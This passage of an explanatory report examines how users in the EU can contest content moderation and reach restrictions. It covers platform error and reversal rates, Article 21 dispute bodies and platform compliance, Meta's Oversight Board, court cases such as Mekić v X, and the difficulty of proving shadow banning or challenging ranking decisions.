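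These are the best figures available, but they come from Meta's assessment of its own decisions. Its labellers can make mistakes, and the measure covers only most of its enforcement. A post that Meta removed correctly under an unfair rule also counts as a success. Still, the one-in-ten error rate is much more informative than a reversal rate of 30% or 40%. It is also less comforting than another figure Meta gives, that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. That share is so small mainly because Meta removes less than 1% of posts.

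The sample allows a rough estimate of how many mistakes appeals correct. Facebook removed 23.8 million posts in the EU in the first half of 2025. If a tenth of those removals were mistakes, that's about 2.4 million. Facebook restored 786,034 posts after appeals, so even if every restoration was justified, appeals corrected only about a third of the mistakes. The true share could be quite different, because the one-in-ten error rate is a worldwide figure from a few months later. Meta also doesn't specify whether its samples include posts it has already restored. If they don't, the original error rate was higher and appeals corrected a smaller share of the mistakes.

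Meta could replace this estimate with a better one. Its *False Positive Volume* (2025) describes a second measure, an estimated count of all the items the company wrongly removed. Comparing that count with restorations of the same posts in each country would show what share of wrongful removals appeals reverse.

The other platforms report the precision of their automated systems under the DSA, and most of the figures are high. Trujillo and colleagues list 99.8% for X, 98% for LinkedIn, 97.6% for TikTok and 86% for users' content on YouTube. As the worked example shows, a platform with such high precision can still reverse a large share of the decisions that users appeal, because few of the people whose posts broke the rules appeal.

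Some of the reported precision figures are hard to believe. Instagram reported 97%, although Meta's own worldwide sampling had put its precision at just above 87% in the same half-year. A precision of 97% would also mean that only 3% of decisions were wrong, yet Instagram's monthly reversals on appeal were equal to 6% of the decisions it made on its own initiative. The 97% could still be accurate. It covers automated systems in the EU, while people may make more mistakes, and some of the successful appeals concerned decisions that followed users' reports. Instagram may also have restored posts that did break its rules. Without the underlying samples, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

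Facebook's older report used a different indicator, the share of automated decisions that Meta later reversed, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. For ordinary posts on Facebook, it ranged from 6% in Slovenian and Romanian to 23% in Italian and 25% in Maltese. The software may be worse at Italian than at Romanian, or Italians may appeal more. Checking a random sample of decisions in each language would settle that. A count of reversals can't, because, as Meta itself warns, it misses errors that nobody corrected and includes some decisions that weren't errors.

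### How long a reversal takes, and what the post has lost

Most platforms decide a typical appeal within hours. The median was 12 minutes on Instagram and more than four days on X. A quick decision helps someone whose post has just disappeared, but 12 minutes leaves little time for a person to consider a difficult case, and the appeal may spend much of that time in a queue.

These medians cover both rejected and successful appeals. They don't show how long the slowest cases take, because an appeal that takes three weeks affects Instagram's median no more than one that takes an hour. They are also measured from when the user appeals, so they leave out the time the user needed to notice the removal and find the form.

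Much less is known about how many views a post loses when it is removed and later restored. Platforms must publish how many decisions they reverse and how quickly, but they don't have to publish how many views a post had before its removal or after its return. No independent study seems to have measured this either.

X's code suggests that a post can lose much of its audience even if the appeal succeeds. The older version that Bekavac and Mayer examined dropped posts more than 48 hours old before ranking them. Under that rule, a post restored after a typical four-day appeal would be too old to appear in the "For you" feed. People could still find it on the author's profile, and X would count the appeal as a success.

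A platform could measure the views lost to a removal by comparing restored posts with similar posts from the same accounts that it never removed. It already has the view counts and the exact times of each removal and restoration. The comparison would matter most for posts tied to a date, such as an invitation to a protest or an ad for a shop's weekend sale, because they may be restored after the event is over.

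## What can a user do after the platform refuses an appeal?

After a failed appeal, users in the EU can take the dispute to an outside body certified under Article 21 of the DSA. Users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads in any country can ask Meta's Oversight Board to hear their case. Users can also sue.

The outside bodies are free for users, but platforms can ignore their decisions. The Oversight Board can bind Meta but hears very few cases. A court can force any platform to obey, but suing usually costs more than a single post is worth.

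### How Article 21 works

An organisation that wants to settle disputes under Article 21 applies to the regulator in its own country. It must show that it has the necessary expertise and is independent of both platforms and users, including financially, according to *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies*, a guide from the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. By September 2026 there were eleven certified bodies, covering different platforms, languages and kinds of dispute. The user chooses among those that fit the case.

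Users can challenge a decision against their own post or account, or a decision to leave up something they reported. Organisations can also bring disputes on their behalf. The DSA lets people skip the platform's own appeal, but Thomas Hughes, who runs the Dublin-based Appeals Centre Europe, said they should go to the platform first (Jahangir, 2025, *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*).

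The platform pays the body's fees. The body may charge the user a nominal fee at most, and if the user wins, the platform must reimburse that fee and the user's other reasonable expenses. A user who loses does not have to pay the platform's costs unless they clearly acted in bad faith.

The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 for a highly complex dispute. The European Commission explains that the platform must engage with the body in good faith, but the body cannot impose a settlement. Paddy Leerssen, who studies the DSA at the University of Amsterdam, told Jahangir that most moderation disputes are worth too little to take to court. Article 21 gives these users a cheaper option.

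### A removed photograph at Appeals Centre Europe

In December 2025, a photographer in Czechia who takes artistic nudes brought a dispute to Appeals Centre Europe. Facebook had removed one of the photographer's pictures, even though both nipples were blurred in line with Meta's rules. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) describes the case and the steps that every dispute follows.

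The user creates an account and fills in a short form, available in seven languages. Staff check that the dispute is within the centre's scope and that the user has supplied enough information. They then ask the platform for the post. Reviewers compare it with the platform's rules, including any exceptions, and take human rights standards into account. They don't decide whether the post is legal.

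In this case, the reviewers disagreed with Meta and recommended restoring the photograph but showing it only to adults, as Meta's policy on nudity provides. Meta did so in March 2026, about three months after the photographer submitted the dispute. During the year covered by the report, the centre took 65 days on average to issue a decision, not counting the time a platform takes to act on it.

If the platform doesn't send the post within 30 days, the centre may make a "default decision" in the user's favour. If the disputed post is still up, reviewers can instead use the link the user gave them.

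The centre does not accept disputes about hacked accounts, impersonation or copyright, so a user can't bring a case there if Meta suspended their account after a hacker misused it.

Appeals Centre Europe began with a grant from the Meta-funded trust that runs the Oversight Board, so its independence deserves scrutiny. Its record shows no obvious favouritism, as it has sided against Meta in more than half of the cases about posts that it could review.

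### Reviewed decisions and default decisions

Between April 2025 and March 2026, the centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It made 10,285 decisions. After reviewing the material, it overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 cases and upheld it in 1,193. The other 7,378 were default decisions.

The centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases it reviewed. Counting default decisions as reversals would raise the rate to 88%, but most of those reversals would have happened because platforms didn't send material, which doesn't show whether the posts broke the rules.

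The next table separates the two kinds of decision. The default figures are approximate, and the figure for accounts is the total minus the other two.

| What the user challenged | Eligible disputes | Default decisions | Decisions after review | Overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A suspended account | more than 5,000 | about 5,000 | fewer than 150 | 35% |
| A removed post | about 2,000 | about 1,200 | nearly 600 | 52% |
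| A reported post left up | nearly 5,000 | about 1,100 | more than 2,100 | 63% |

People with suspended accounts often have the most to lose, but they were the least likely to get a real review. Meta sent the relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts. Platforms sometimes say they cannot find the post that led to the suspension, or send only the text of the user's profile. Hughes told Courthouse News that platforms often blame "operational limitations" (*Big Tech’s moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe’s appeals system*).

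Even the 35% is hard to interpret, because platforms may find it easiest to send material when the violation is plain. In one such case, the centre upheld the suspension of a Dutch TikTok user who had praised throwing a brick into someone's apartment. If the missing cases are less clear-cut, the true share of wrongful suspensions among these disputes is higher than 35%, but it could also be lower.

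About half of the decisions made after review concern posts reported as hate speech. In 1,433 cases where a platform had left such a post up, the centre disagreed with the platform 70% of the time. The rate was 83% for TikTok, 74% for Instagram, 61% for Facebook and 58% for YouTube.

More than 1,000 of the disputes the centre was able to review about posts left up came from three organisations: DigiQ in Slovakia, the "Never Again" Association in Poland and Media Diversity Institute Global in Belgium. Groups that monitor hate speech know the rules and can choose strong examples, so a 70% rate doesn't mean that platforms wrongly reject 70% of all hate speech reports. Still, platforms had already received reports of these posts and decided to leave them up. DigiQ won 84% of its cases, most of them about posts in Slovak, which suggests that moderation in smaller languages should be examined more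 closely.

For reported posts in all other categories, the centre overturned a little under half of the decisions. It upheld the platform's decision in 69% of misinformation cases, where reviewers may find it harder to establish that a post broke a rule.

The caseload has grown quickly since then. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) counts 43,000 disputes from October 2025 to September 2026, which overlaps the earlier period by six months. Scams are now the largest group of eligible disputes. The centre found violations in 86% of more than 1,000 cases where platforms had left a reported scam online, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026).

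Even 43,000 is small compared with the number of appeals that fail. In late 2025, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest together left about 3 million appealed decisions unchanged each month in the EU. The centre receives about 3,600 disputes a month, or roughly one for every 850 of those decisions.

### User Rights and the other bodies

User Rights, in Berlin, received 8,749 cases in the period covered by its 2025 report and declared 4,281 of them inadmissible. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that User Rights found 84.4% of the platforms' decisions unjustified in the proceedings it concluded. The rate was 72.1% in cases with a substantive legal review, which is the better figure to compare with Appeals Centre Europe's 59%. The two bodies receive different disputes, so the gap doesn't show that User Rights is more lenient towards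 users.

Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for Tremau, which sells moderation software and advice to platforms. They have an interest in the system's success but are open about its failures. User Rights had to decide 66% of its cases about restricted content without the material it needed, and nearly all of those decisions favoured the user.

Before it rules, User Rights also sends the platform the user's explanation and invites it to reconsider. Platforms reversed their decisions at this stage in 35.8% of completed cases, though the rate was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. For a Facebook user, this may be the first time Meta receives their explanation, since Meta's own appeal form had no room for one.

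The smaller bodies also have trouble getting platforms to cooperate. The Central European Appeals Hub in Slovakia, which had concluded 165 cases, says some platforms sent only brief or standardised answers. RTR, the Austrian body, reports that a complicated registration process with platforms hampered about 44% of its admissible cases. Hungary's body accepts cases only in Hungarian and, like Appeals Centre Europe, turns away people who lost an account after a hack.

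Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), a newer body in Dublin, covers disputes that Appeals Centre Europe leaves out. It opened on 8 September and deals only with allegedly illegal content, such as deepfakes shared without consent.

### Do platforms carry out the decisions?

User Rights publishes the clearest compliance figures. They show how often the platform ended up handling the post or account as User Rights thought it should, and how often the person who complained got what they wanted.

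| Platform | Outcome matched User Rights' view | Complainant got what they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | nearly 90% | 69% |
| LinkedIn | not given | 53% |
| Meta's platforms | about 13% | below 7% |

The first measure is 64.9% across all platforms, but it includes cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform and nothing had to change. The second, the share of complainants who got the result they wanted, is more useful to someone deciding whether to file a dispute. It was about seven in ten on TikTok but fewer than one in fourteen on Meta's platforms.

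Appeals Centre Europe cannot calculate how often platforms carry out its decisions because they don't consistently tell it what they have done. Cooperation looked more promising in the centre's first months. By August 2025, Meta had carried out about 100 reversals and TikTok had carried out roughly half of the decisions against it, according to Courthouse News' *EU watchdog overturns social media giants in most user appeals*.

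The centre later had much less success with hate speech. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on cases from the three monitoring groups but knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. In separate cases, it found that 20 racist Instagram comments posted around a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray all broke Meta's rules, but several were still online when it published its report.

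TikTok's strong record with User Rights may not extend to every dispute body or kind of dispute. In March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe received a dispute about a TikTok video that used AI to fabricate a newsreader's remarks about the war in Ukraine. It found that the video broke TikTok's rules, but the video was still up in mid-April.

### The five problems in the Commission's study

The *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an outside study published by the European Commission on 13 November 2026, reports that the system is operating and developing but needs clearer law, more consistent procedures and better cooperation. It identifies problems with eligibility, the exchange of case information, how platforms tell users about out-of-court settlement, fees, and the implementation of decisions. It does not judge whether any of the largest platforms has broken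 the law.

The ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), a position paper from ten certified dispute bodies, includes several of the bodies' specific complaints. They wrote it partly as evidence for the study, so it gives their side of each dispute.

The argument over eligibility is about a phrase in Article 20, which covers decisions based on "information" that a user provided. Some platforms argue that they suspended an account for the user's behaviour, so Article 21 doesn't cover the case. Dispute settlement bodies accept this if the user spread malware or logged in from a blocked device. They reject it if the "behaviour" was posting several things that broke the rules, because each strike against the account was for a particular post.

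The bodies have the stronger argument about repeated violations. Under the platform's interpretation, a user could challenge the removal of each of five posts but not the resulting suspension. The bodies say platforms have excluded thousands of cases by using the word "behaviour" broadly.

Some platforms also refuse to engage with a dispute body once a penalty has expired. In one example, a user posted about an election candidate on 25 November. The platform removed the post the next day and restored it on 3 December, two days after the vote. It then told the dispute body that no dispute remained. A ruling could still establish that the removal was wrong and lead the platform to cancel any strike, although it could not restore the lost audience. If expired penalties could not be reviewed, a platform could avoid outside review by keeping its penalties short.

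Disagreements about case information are partly about context, because a reviewer judging a reported comment may need to see the rest of the thread and the video it appeared under. Platforms often send only the comment, citing data protection law. In 2025 YouTube refused to share material with Appeals Centre Europe, saying the centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards. Hughes called this explanation "disingenuous and misleading". YouTube and the centre have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has begun to send content, but it still maintains that disputes about comments fall outside the DSA.

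Many users never learn that they can go to an outside body. In one appeal process described by the ODS Network, users learned that they "may be able to" use a certified dispute body only if they opened a link labelled "Information for people in the EU". The bodies want platforms to tell users about their right to outside review in the original notice, in the answer to an appeal and on a separate web page. Hughes believes the quality of this information is the main reason some platforms produce so many more disputes than others.

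The ODS Network wants platforms to have a duty to reply to decisions that go against them, and a presumption that they will comply unless they have compelling reasons not to. The duty to reply is a modest request, and users would at least learn why nothing changed. The presumption would make the decisions nearly binding, which lawmakers deliberately avoided because they feared handing the work of courts to private organisations.

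The European Commission is evaluating the whole DSA, including Article 21. It opened a call for evidence on 4 December 2026 and aims to finish by November 2027, according to *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*.

### Does free access reward volume over quality?

The fee problem comes from a laboratory experiment from 2018 and 2019. Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec recreated content moderation as a game and found that an outside dispute process made the platform's decisions more accurate. But users had to pay a significant fee to complain. If they won, the platform refunded the fee and paid for the dispute process. The outcome was binding.

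Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) argue in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* that the DSA lost the features that made this work. The Commission's first draft used a similar fee model, but the final law made the user's fee nominal and optional. Because users choose the body, any body that charges them is at a disadvantage. Appeals Centre Europe announced a €5 fee but never charged it, the Italian body dropped a planned €10 fee, and Hungary abolished its fee of about €10 in March 2026.

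As a result, a user risks no money by filing a weak complaint, while the platform pays even if it wins. Sullivan and colleagues conclude that the fees now drive "quantity" instead of quality, and they call for empirical research. They draw on their work with the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, an industry group that speaks for platforms in talks with the dispute bodies, so they also represent the platforms' interests.

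The ODS Network addressed many of the same points in a position published in May, before this article appeared. It says national regulators already check that fees are reasonable and don't exceed costs. It thinks platforms should also pay for default decisions, because they cause them by not cooperating. It sees no worrying pattern of abuse, and argues that many complaints from one organisation are not abuse in themselves. To improve quality, it proposes that platforms reimburse such organisations for the cost of preparing good cases.

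Appeals Centre Europe sides with users in 59% of the cases it reviews, which it probably wouldn't do if most complaints were baseless. But the centre produces that figure itself, and it has some reason to favour users because it competes for them. Having independent experts review a random sample of its decisions would be a much better test of whether the complaints have merit.

The payment rule can also create a bias against platforms. Impress Dispute Resolutions says platforms bear the costs of cases decided in the user's favour. If it earns nothing from other cases, it has a financial reason to find against platforms. Charging the platform in every case removes that incentive but makes the platform's costs depend less on its mistakes. The platform can still save money by making fewer mistakes, because fewer users will then have a reason to complain.

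Bringing back a real fee for users would deter some weak complaints, but it would also deter people with good ones, especially when the dispute is over a single post. A fee is harder to justify while Meta carries out so few decisions. The experiment tested a fee together with a binding outcome, so it doesn't show that charging users would improve Europe's current system.

### Meta's Oversight Board

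The Oversight Board hears a small number of cases and tries to use them to change Meta's rules for everyone. A user must normally finish Meta's own appeal process first. Meta then gives them a reference number, which they use to apply on the Board's website. Meta can also refer cases to the Board.

A committee of Board members looks for cases that are difficult, important or likely to affect many other users. A five-member panel usually considers each case, and a majority of the full Board must approve its decision. In 2023, the Board received about 400,000 appeals and issued just over 50 decisions, or about one decision for every 8,000 appeals. A user with an ordinary complaint is therefore unlikely to get a hearing, even if Meta was obviously wrong.

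When the Board considers taking a case, it asks Meta to look at the post again, and Meta often reverses its decision. Meta restored the fifteen breast cancer posts this way. The Board publishes short rulings on some of these cases to record the mistake. It overturns Meta in most of the cases it decides, but those cases are far from a random sample.

Meta has promised to carry out the Board's decision on a post unless doing so could break the law. Where feasible, it also applies the decision to identical posts in the same context. Meta must respond publicly to the Board's broader recommendations but can reject them.

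Some of the Board's recommendations have led Meta to change rules that affect far more people than the Board could hear cases from. In March 2024, the Board urged Meta to stop automatically removing posts that used the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", to refer to someone on Meta's list of dangerous individuals. The word had led to more removals than any other word or phrase on Meta's platforms. That July, Meta agreed to allow such posts unless they also showed signs of violence or broke another rule. Meta also expanded its labelling of AI-generated images, video and audio in 2024, after the Board criticised its rule on manipulated video as too narrow.

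Meta has refused other requests. In 2023, the Board ruled that Meta should remove a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents with violence. The Board also recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but did not suspend his accounts.

Even a recommendation that Meta accepts may not fully solve the problem, as the later removal of the fifteen breast cancer posts shows.

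### Going to court

Users in the EU can sue before, during or after a dispute under Article 21. Eder and colleagues suggest that a well-reasoned decision from a dispute body can help a user judge whether a lawsuit is worthwhile. The decision could also save a lawyer some work, although the court doesn't have to follow it.

Consumers in the EU can generally sue a platform in the courts of the country where they live. For cross-border claims of up to €5,000, the European Small Claims Procedure uses standard forms and doesn't require a lawyer. A creator who uses an account mainly for business may not count as a consumer, and the platform's terms may then require them to sue in another country, such as Ireland.

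The main financial risk of suing is losing, because in much of Europe the losing side pays at least part of the winner's legal costs. In Germany, where fees depend on the value of the dispute, someone who loses a €5,000 case in the first court can expect to pay roughly €2,500 to €3,000 for both sides' lawyers and the court. A user who wins gets most of their costs back but often has to pay their lawyer and the court fee in advance. Appealing the court's decision adds to the costs.

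A full case can also take years. In July 2021, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled for two users about three years after Facebook had removed their posts. It held that Facebook's terms were invalid because they did not commit the company to telling users about removals and giving them a chance to respond. The ruling helped other users in Germany too.

Urgent court proceedings are faster. Bits of Freedom won its first ruling against Meta within about a month, although Dutch users waited another three months for most of the changes. The organisation had legal support and a case that affected millions of people. Someone who has lost one post will rarely find a lawsuit worth the trouble, but a business losing sales every day might. Unlike a dispute body, a court can order the platform to restore an account and fine it for every day it refuses.

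## Can a user contest a loss of reach or a ranking decision?

A court or dispute body can review a decision only if someone can show that the platform made one. That is easy when a post has disappeared or an account is locked, but much harder when a post is still up and few people see it. The platform may have penalised the post, or its ranking system may have predicted that people would not be interested. EU law entitles the user to an explanation and an appeal in the first case but not in the second.

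### Why a penalty and a weak post can look the same

Suppose a physiotherapist's Instagram posts usually get 10,000 views, 2,000 of them from her followers. One week, her views drop sharply. The table shows what she might see in each case, using invented numbers.

| What happened | Views from followers | Views from others | Must the platform explain it under the DSA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A normal week | 2,000 | 8,000 | No |
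| The platform demoted the post for breaking a rule | 400 | 1,600 | Yes |
| The platform stopped recommending her account | 2,000 | 0 | Yes, if it thought she broke its rules |
| The system predicted that few people would like the post | 400 | 1,600 | No |

If all of a user's remaining views came from followers, she could reasonably suspect that the platform had stopped recommending her posts. But she couldn't tell whether the platform had demoted them or they were just weak.

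Under the DSA, whether a user can contest a loss of reach depends on the platform's reason for it. Platforms must explain restrictions on visibility, including demotion, that they impose because they consider something illegal or against their terms (Article 17), and users can complain about those restrictions (Article 20). A low ranking score based on a model's predictions is not a restriction of that kind. X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75, which affects nearly everyone who posts, but nobody receives a statement of reasons for it.

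Accounts that a platform won't recommend are a harder case. Meta's guidelines for recommendations are stricter than its content rules, so Instagram can allow a post but not recommend it. The better reading is that these guidelines are part of Meta's terms, though Meta could argue that such a post breaks no rule and that there is nothing to explain. The DSA defines terms and conditions by what they do, whatever a company calls them. Leerssen (2024) also points out in *The DSA's first shadow banning case* that the law's definition of content moderation includes measures that affect visibility.

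Some ranking signals are also hard to separate from moderation. Instagram uses a language model's estimate of how informative a post is, and a low estimate could reduce the post's reach without any suggestion that it broke a rule. A platform that wants to avoid explaining its demotions therefore has a reason to replace rules with quality scores.

### Mekić v X

On 11 October 2023, Danny Mekić, a PhD student in Amsterdam with more than 20,000 followers on X, shared a news article about criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for child abuse images. The post contained the Dutch word for child pornography. X's software flagged the post and restricted his whole account. Mekić learned of the restriction two days later, when other users told him they couldn't find him.

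X later acknowledged that the restriction had removed his account from the suggestions people saw when they tried to mention him, and had hidden his posts from search results and from the timelines of people who didn't follow him. X lifted the restriction on 16 October, after a review found it unjustified, but didn't tell him. He learned which post had caused it from a letter X's lawyers sent in January 2024.

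Mekić represented himself in two cases. He brought a European small claim based on his contract and the DSA, and he made a separate request under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, for the information X held about him.

In the small claim, the Court of Amsterdam (2024) rejected X's argument that Article 17 did not apply because it covers specific posts and X had restricted an account. The court reasoned that making an account less visible also makes each of its posts less visible. X also argued that it handles too many posts to be expected to send the explanations Article 17 requires. The court found that X had not substantiated this, and noted that the DSA places extra duties on large platforms. One effect of the restriction was to keep the user's posts out of strangers' timelines, so the ruling supports treating a loss of recommendations as a restriction, at least when the platform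 suspects a violation.

Some summaries overstate what Mekić won. The court found that X had breached Article 17 but refused to formally declare this, because he now knew the reason for the restriction and had not claimed any harm from the missing notice. The court did declare that X had broken its contract with him. X's terms let it withdraw paid features at any time for any reason, which the court considered unfair to consumers. Mekić received $1.87, about six days of his $9.68 monthly subscription, and X had to give him a proper point of contact or pay €100 a day.

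The refusal shows a weakness in the duty to explain. X gave its reasons only after Mekić had sued, and by then the court saw nothing left to order. A platform risks little by waiting for a lawsuit before it explains itself, since hardly anyone will sue over a few days of lost reach.

The same court had issued the data protection ruling a day earlier (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024). The GDPR gives people extra rights when software alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. X argued that its decision was not fully automated because people had set the system's parameters. The court rejected this because no person had taken part in the decision to restrict Mekić's account. It considered the effect significant because he used the account professionally and because a suspected link to child abuse could have serious consequences for him.

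The court ordered X to tell Mekić which factors its software had used, so that he could challenge the decision. X also had to disclose any reputation scores and labels on his account, and his record in Guano, an internal system that logs every action X takes on an account. The court added that he had no right to the algorithm itself. X would owe €4,000 for each day it failed to comply.

This GDPR test depends on how a decision affects someone, not on whether the platform thinks they broke a rule. A creator whose income collapsed after a ranking change could therefore try to use it, but they would first have to identify a decision about them. Mekić could do this because X had restricted his account on a particular date for a particular post.

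### Two and a half years for the records

In August 2024, X offered Mekić some of the information if he signed a non-disclosure agreement, and he refused. The district court upheld the penalty payments the following March, finding that X could have complied but chose not to, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions*. X also released his Guano notes with large parts blacked out. He had received only about 10% of his data, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026).

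On 14 April 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely sided with Mekić. The dispute over X's records of the five-day restriction had taken two and a half years. The judges read the unredacted notes and tested X's reasons for each kind of redaction, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026). X could withhold employees' names and the exact times of automated actions, but very little else.

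The Dutch consumer and market regulator, ACM, had turned down Mekić's request for enforcement in March 2025, partly because he was already in court. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak* ("Answers to parliamentary questions about the court ruling"), State Secretary van Bruggen (2026) defended the regulator's freedom to set priorities. Van Bruggen also wrote that the appeal ruling applied existing law, and that making X obey it was a matter for the two parties. Users in Mekić's position can therefore rely on the same rights, but they may have to enforce them without the regulator's help.

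Tom Vandendriessche, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, recovered far more money. In June 2024, the Court of Appeal in Ghent ordered Meta to pay him €27,279 for advertising costs and €500 for damage to his reputation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued ruling regarding lawsuit alleging unlawful shadow ban on Facebook*. Meta had restricted the reach of his Facebook page from February to December 2021, before the DSA applied. The court relied on the GDPR and held that mentioning "automated processing" in a privacy policy does not adequately tell users about automated decisions, the European Audiovisual Observatory (2025) reports. Most people who lose an audience don't have advertising bills like his to show a judge.

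### What platforms disclose about lost reach

Platforms now tell users about some of these restrictions. Instagram's Account Status page lists posts that Meta has removed. Since December 2022 it has also shown professional accounts whether Instagram can recommend their posts to people who don't follow them. If it can't, the user can edit or delete the post responsible, or ask for a review. TikTok tells creators when a video is ineligible for the "For You" feed and lets them appeal. In the spring of 2023, X began labelling some posts whose reach it limits, though it gave Mekić no notice that October.

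If the physiotherapist's Account Status page is complete and up to date and shows no problems, she can rule out the restrictions Meta reports there, but she still won't know why her views fell.

Platforms can review demotions in large numbers. In early 2025, EU users appealed hundreds of thousands of demotions on Facebook, which reversed nearly a third of them.

Entries in the EU's public database of moderation decisions can record demotion separately from removal, age restriction and labelling. They also show whether the platform acted because of the law or its own terms, and whether it used automation, but not how many views the post lost. The database doesn't include ordinary ranking, and it includes a demotion only if the platform reports it. Trujillo and colleagues found millions of X's decisions missing, so a post without an entry may still have been moderated.

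The European Commission can investigate these gaps with information that users don't have. The case it opened against Meta in April 2024 included the demotion of political content on Facebook and Instagram. Leerssen saw this as an important opportunity to test the duty to explain demotions. Meta's November 2026 commitments deal with reporting and appeal forms, so they don't settle whether Meta should have explained those demotions.

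### Can outsiders measure shadow banning?

Whether a user can contest a loss of reach depends on the kind of restriction. Anyone can check whether an account comes up in search, which is how other users discovered the restriction on Mekić's account. Leerssen notes that demotion in recommendations is much harder to prove, because the post still appears to some people and nobody outside the company knows how many should have seen it.

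The largest studies have looked for accounts missing from search or replies hidden from view. *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (2021), by Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan, used data on more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles. Restricted accounts tended to interact with other restricted accounts, which made Twitter's explanation that the restrictions were bugs statistically unlikely. *Silenced on social media* (2023), by Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes, repeatedly tested about 25,000 American accounts. Shadow bans were rare overall, but more likely for accounts that behaved like bots and less likely for verified accounts.

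Both studies examined Twitter before it became X, and neither could measure how far a ranking system pushed a post down in people's feeds. The clusters may have formed because Twitter penalised people for who they interacted with, or because people who talk to each other post similar things and trigger the same rule.

Comparisons are also difficult because people use "shadow banning" to mean different things. The law firm BDK Advokati notes that the term now covers everything from complete suppression to reduced visibility in search and recommendations. Surveys that ask people whether they have been shadow banned mostly measure whether they suspect it.

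In February 2026 a Berlin appeals court ordered X to give researchers data on the reach and engagement of posts about Hungary's April election, according to Reuters' *German court orders X to grant data access for Hungary election research* (2026). Researchers could use such data to check whether one party's posts reached fewer people than another's, but they would still need X's internal records to learn whether a penalty was the cause. D64 (2026), a German digital policy association, complained that month that shadow banning was barely provable and researchers had too little access to data.

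Guano suggests a more direct test, in which a regulator could take a random sample of accounts, look up every visibility restriction in the platform's own log, and check how many of the users received a notice. That would measure undisclosed restrictions without guessing from view counts.

### Should users be able to contest ordinary ranking?

The main argument for a right to contest ranking decisions is that they can do the same harm as penalties. A shop that loses 80% of its audience loses the same sales whether the platform penalised it or changed a formula. A right that covers only penalties also gives platforms a reason to present penalties as ranking decisions. Users currently have almost no way to contest ranking. Of the ranking elements that Guo and Wei found in apps, only 2% offered one.

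Opponents can reply that there is no single decision to reverse. When the physiotherapist's post reaches 2,000 people instead of 10,000, the platform has made thousands of predictions about different viewers, and a reviewer would not know which one to correct. The theory of contestability supports this objection. Freiesleben and colleagues define a wrong decision as one that departs from a true answer, such as whether a borrower would have repaid a loan, but a post has no true position in a feed. They also accept that a decision can be contested when equally good models disagree about it. Two equally good ranking models would probably put almost any feed in a different order, so nearly every ranking would be contestable.

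That argument is convincing against appeals over a post's position, but much weaker against appeals over an input used in many predictions. If the platform's software has labelled the physiotherapist's account as adult content because her videos show bare backs, a reviewer can judge whether the label is right.

X's scores last only minutes and its weights keep changing, so a reviewer could also rarely reconstruct the feed that someone complained about. But a label can stay on an account for months, and X already logs the actions it takes on accounts. The platform can correct the label and let the system score future posts again, which doesn't require the old feed.

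Reach is also relative, so if a reviewer moved one post into a feed, another would drop out without its author having a say. A post restored after an appeal also competes with other people's posts, but people don't generally consider this unfair because it competes on the same terms. Correcting a wrong label would likewise give the physiotherapist equal treatment but not her 10,000 views, which may disappoint people who believe their work deserves a bigger audience.

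Some experimental evidence supports the fear that disclosure helps manipulators. In *All Eyes on the Ranker*, a study of search results, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) exploited a known weakness in a ranking model. They added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the title and summary of an unrelated biography, which moved it from 17th place into the top five results for the painkiller.

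However, a user who asks about their own account needs a different kind of information. In *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG* ("The right of access under Article 15 GDPR"), an expert opinion for the Mekić appeal, Irion, Leerssen and Metikos argued that a moderation log shows the results of X's systems and not their logic, so bad actors could probably not reconstruct the systems from it. The appeal judges mostly agreed after seeing the notes. X could not explain how telling Mekić about "not safe for work" labels would help anyone evade its systems, and some of the spam labels it wanted to hide were out of date. The judges accepted that exact times could reveal how fast X reacts, which would help people who run bots, so they let X give only the day. X has since published its ranking weights, which disclose more about how the system works than one person's labels would.

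Cost is a better reason for caution. Leerssen has warned that explaining every moderation decision could be very expensive, though he considers this mostly theoretical while platforms comply so poorly. A duty to explain ordinary ranking would be many times larger, because ranking affects every post and every viewer.

### Contesting the profile or the rule

If individual results are unsuitable for appeal, users could instead contest the information the platform holds or infers about them. This fits another of Freiesleben and colleagues' grounds, that the decision relied on wrong information about a person and would change if that information were corrected. The GDPR already gives people rights to see their personal data and have mistakes corrected, and Instagram viewers can correct the interests Meta has inferred about them.

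For people who post, the approach works best when the information can be clearly wrong, as with an adult label on a physiotherapist's account. It works badly for predictions. If the system predicts that the physiotherapist's followers will scroll past long videos, and they usually do, she has no error to report. She also has to know that a label exists before she can dispute it. Platforms could make both far easier by showing account-wide labels on pages such as Account Status, with an appeal button beside each.

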